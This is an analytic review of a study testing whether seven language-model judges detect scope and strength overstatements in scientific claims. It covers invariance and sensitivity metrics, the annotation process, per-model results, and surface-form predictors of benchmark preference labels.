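A judge of scientific writing has to notice small changes as well as drastic ones, such as the removal of all the evidence from a file, because a word or two can turn a sound claim into an overstatement. Suppose a field study supports the sentence "The method improves performance in this basin". An editor could overstate it in two ways.

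| Kind of edit | Edited sentence |
|---|---|
| Scope | The method improves performance in all basins. |
| Strength | The method substantially and consistently improves performance in this basin. |

The scope edit makes the claim cover more situations. The strength edit covers the same situation but makes the claim bolder. Chen and colleagues tested whether seven language models notice such edits when judging whether a claim goes further than its evidence. Their scores for invariance (S) and sensitivity (R) are:

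S = share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict alone

R = share of verdicts that change after an edit that alters the correct verdict

Both tests have older forms. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted them from software engineering and tried them on programs that rate how positive a tweet to an airline is. Replacing one place name with another should not change the rating, and adding "You are lame" should not make it more positive. Google's commercial program failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases. R is a stricter measure than the second test, which a program would always pass if it gave every tweet the same rating.

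In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues asked experts to edit test questions slightly, usually in ways that changed the right answer. For example, changing "two" to "three" makes a true caption about two dogs false. Models did up to 25% worse on these contrast sets than on the original questions. One of the scores gives credit only if the model answers every version correctly. R, as defined, counts any change of verdict, so a judge would get full marks even if it called the sound claim overstated and the overstated one sound.

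### Why an average misleads

A judge that never changes its verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes it after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that neither score limits the other. For any probabilities s and r, a judge could keep its verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and change it with probability r after a meaningful one, which gives S = s and R = r. But such a judge has to distinguish harmless edits from meaningful ones. A judge that can't tell them apart changes its verdict with the same probability p after both, so S = 1 − p, R = p, and their average is 0.5 whatever p is.

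An average of 0.5 therefore means that the judge cannot distinguish real changes from harmless ones. A higher average does not show which kind of error the judge makes. A judge with S = 0.95 and R = 0.35 has the same average as one with S = 0.65 and R = 0.65, but the first misses most real changes, while the second changes 35% of its verdicts when an editor only reformats the text.

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that no single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one, but the lower of the two scores can. It is 0 both for a judge that never changes its verdict and for one that always does, and it is 1 only for a perfect judge. However, it would not show which of the two scores was low.

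### Deciding which edits matter

The models that wrote, checked and judged the edits came from three separate families, so no family assessed its own output. The checking model made sure that the facts and register stayed the same, that the length changed little, and that each edit changed only scope or only strength. It is easy to change both by mistake. In the paper's introduction, for example, "may improve performance in this basin" becomes "improves performance in all basins", which removes a hedge as well as widening the scope.

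Three annotators then decided whether each edit mattered. They read all 478 pairs of sentences along with the evidence, without knowing which sentence was the original, and chose the one that claimed more than the evidence allowed, if either did. On average, two annotators agreed 85% of the time. The majority confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the correct verdict.

An earlier version of the experiment shows why a model should not make this decision. The checking model could reject an edit if it judged that the claim had not become broader, and it rejected all 12 strength edits it was given. Each time, it acknowledged the change but denied that it mattered. Filtering this way would have kept only the edits that a model could already recognise as making the claim broader, so the judges would have looked more sensitive than they are.

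Chen and colleagues kept 96 of the 190 edits meant to be harmless. Those 96 changed the formatting, the order of clauses or the register. They had also planned two kinds of edit that lengthened the text, but dropped them because the annotators disagreed too often about whether such edits were harmless. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", made a claim that the evidence didn't support. Without these longer edits, S doesn't measure how the judges respond to length, which swayed several judges in the rewriting experiments.

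### Comparing judges at similar invariance

A judge can get a high R just by changing its verdicts often. This happened in an earlier experiment by Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They made 2,400 altered answers, 516 with only harmless changes and the rest with errors. GPT-4-Turbo scored the original and altered answers with and without a grading rubric. The table shows how often its score changed.

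| Alteration | With rubric | Without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 4% | 29% |
| Writing error | 15% | 43% |
| Factual error | 27% | 46% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 20% | 43% |
| Reasoning error | 67% | 75% |

Much of the judge's apparent sensitivity to errors without the rubric was instability, since it also changed far more scores after harmless alterations. If we subtract the rate for harmless alterations from the rate for each kind of error, factual errors add 23 points with the rubric and 17 without, and reasoning errors add 63 and 46. The rubric comes out ahead on three of the four kinds of error, although Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that simpler instructions worked better for this kind of scoring.

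These results also contradict Chen and colleagues' suggestion that nobody had measured whether judges respond to real changes. With the rubric, GPT-4-Turbo had already shown the main pattern they report, high invariance and low sensitivity. Their paper adds the distinction between scope and strength and a fairer way to compare judges.

For that comparison, each judge gives each claim a grade, and the researchers choose the cutoff that turns the grade into a verdict. Suppose a judge grades claims from 0 to 10 and an edit lowers a grade from 8 to 6. The verdict changes if every grade below 7 means "overstated", but not if the cutoff is 5. Moving the cutoff so that more real changes alter the verdict also tends to let more harmless ones alter it, so improving one score usually lowers the other. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the judges at cutoffs that kept S at 0.90 or higher.

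### What the judges noticed

| Judge | S | R | R for scope | R for strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
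| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts after harmless edits but changed only 31.9% after edits that should have changed them. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 44% of the real changes. Llama 4 Scout's scores averaged 0.536, barely above 0.5, the score of a judge that cannot tell the two kinds of edit apart.

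All seven models are small or inexpensive, so the results don't show how well the strongest models would do. It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond science. Chen and colleagues count four domains but don't name them, and their instructions for making the edits refer only to scientific sentences.

Random variation between repeated runs explains little of the observed sensitivity. Even at temperature 0, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its exact grade for only 41% of identical inputs. But this variation would also change verdicts after harmless edits, and only 8% of those verdicts changed at the chosen cutoff.

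Judges do better when the violation is larger. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) altered 16 records of AI agents at work so that each broke the grading rules. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 14 of them correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11.

A judge can also fail to respond to a change in the standard. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four judges a more lenient rubric for deciding whether something was unsafe. Only 32.0% to 70.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, though nearly all of those went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. Unlike R, these rates have no obvious target, because a more lenient rubric doesn't necessarily make every item safe.

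A judge's real sensitivity could be higher than measured, because it may detect a change that its grades are too coarse to express. GLM-4.7 Flash's grades allowed only two usable cuts, which may partly explain its low R. Having only two cuts also gave the researchers little choice of where to set S, so its S is 0.979, well above the minimum of 0.90.

Other experiments suggest that scales with more levels reveal more changes in judgments, including unwanted ones. In *JudgeSense* (2026), which tested 25 judges, rewording the request lowered agreement by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the other three tasks. Dev and colleagues found judges less stable when grading essays from 1 to 6 than when answering yes or no. A coarse scale can therefore both raise S and lower R. But coarseness is only part of the problem. Doddapaneni and colleagues found explanations that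 mentioned an error although the score had not changed, and giving the judge five levels instead of three helped only slightly.

Some of the edits may also have left the correct verdict unchanged, even though most annotators thought they changed it. A judge that rightly kept its verdict would then count as having missed a change. If one edit in ten were like this, the average R for the remaining edits would be about 0.35 instead of 0.319, so such edits probably explain only a small part of the low score.

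### Is strength harder to notice than scope?

The judges were more sensitive to scope than to strength, by 0.121 on average (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 0.33. All seven judges differed in this direction, though Llama's difference was only 0.003. Their results are not independent, because they all read the same sentences.

Length doesn't explain the gap. Both kinds of edit typically changed the length by about 5%, and the gap appeared whether the edit lengthened or shortened the sentence. The rates for each type of edit are more informative than the two averages.

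| Edit | Group | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a standing property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "markedly" | Strength | 23.5% |
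| Remove a hedge, such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | Harmless | 8.4% |
| Make the register more formal | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Harmless | 2.9% |

One type of edit in the strength group seems to belong in the scope group. If a study found that a method works in dry months, removing "in dry months" extends the claim to the whole year. Moving this type would widen the gap from 0.12 to about 0.16. The strength group would then contain only edits to hedges and intensifiers, and the judges missed more than three quarters of those.

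Chen and colleagues take the gap as evidence against treating overstatement as a single quantity, as *RIGOURATE* (2026) does when it gives each claim one score for how far its wording exceeds the evidence. But a single quantity could produce the same gap if the scope edits were larger overstatements. Changing one basin to all basins may exaggerate a finding much more than deleting "may" does. The annotators identified which sentence claimed too much but didn't rate by how much. They agreed about equally often on both kinds of edit, which suggests that the two were equally easy to recognise, but they could still have differed in size. Asking people to rate the size of each overstatement would make it possible to compare scope and strength edits of the same size.

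The checking model showed a similar difference between the two kinds of edit. It flagged the edited sentence as claiming more than the original for 24.1% of scope edits and 8.8% of strength edits. No person had confirmed those pairs, so the scope edits may just have succeeded more often in making the sentence claim more.

The paper also has no data for its abstract's claim that pressure to be accurate has opposite effects on scope and strength. The results section lists both effects as not measured, yet the abstract offers them as an explanation for an earlier finding by Peters and Chin-Yee that asking models for accuracy made them overgeneralise more. The paper appears to have no replies or independent replications so far.

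### Predicting human votes from surface form

Researchers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with existing labels. Chen and colleagues tested whether a partial-input baseline could predict those labels from the surface form of the answers alone. They trained three simple predictors, one on length, one on counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and one on short sequences of characters. None was given evidence for checking the answers. The table shows how often the best predictor picked the preferred answer of a pair. Guessing would be right half the time.

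| Collection | How the preferred answer was determined | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Answer's role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Answer's role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Answer's role in the pair | 54.7% |

In the last three collections, the benchmark's makers designed each pair to have one better answer. The paper gives a range of 55% to 67% for five collections, but that range comes from only these four. The fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers, so it has no result for pairs.

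RewardBench tried to stop models from succeeding by favouring long answers, but this created a new shortcut. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench pairs answers in three different styles, so style is a weaker clue to which answer is better, and its labels were the hardest to predict.

"Surface form" is not quite accurate for the third predictor, which used sequences of three to five characters. These can include whole short words and parts of longer ones, so the predictor had access to some of the content.

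In Chen and colleagues' results, surface form was about as useful for single answers as for pairs. This doesn't support their further claim that the problem becomes visible only when the predictor compares two answers, as judges usually do. They report results for single answers as kappa, which is 0 at chance level, but emphasise percentages for pairs, where chance is 50%. When both are expressed as kappa, the values are 0.300 for single answers and 0.348 for pairs on MT-Bench, 0.303 and 0.249 on RewardBench, and 0.221 and 0.095 on RM-Bench.

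**What the votes show about people.** A predictor can match 67.4% of human votes even if the voters didn't care about surface form. A longer answer may be better because it includes a step that the shorter one omits. The answers in MT-Bench also come from models of very different ability, each with its own style. A predictor that learned to recognise a weak model's style could predict many votes by people who had read every answer carefully. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the voters really preferred a certain length. These results also don't show that any judge uses the same features.

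Surface form makes a judge's agreement with people weaker evidence that it judges well. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) also argue that such agreement doesn't establish that a judge measures its stated criterion. Their system designs separate tests for each criterion, since whether an edit matters depends on what is being judged. Its faithfulness tests ranked 11 judges much as a human-labelled benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.852, compared with 0.100 for Dev and colleagues' fixed set of tests. This comparison still used human labels as the standard, so it doesn't show which ranking is right where the tests and labels differ.

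Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how far human agreement exceeds the surface predictor's score, as a measure of how much a collection can reveal about a judge. They don't give that difference for the public collections, and it wouldn't show how a particular judge reached its score. Two judges could each agree with 75% of the MT-Bench votes for different reasons.

| | Agreement where the surface predictor is right | Agreement where it is wrong | Overall |
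|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 100% | 23% | 75% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 65% | 75% |

Judge 1 could be following surface form most of the time, and it usually disagrees with the voters when surface form favors the option they rejected. Judge 2 agrees with most of the votes even on those pairs, so it must be using something the predictor lacks. Reporting agreement separately for the 32.6% of pairs that the surface predictor gets wrong would distinguish the two judges without new human labels.
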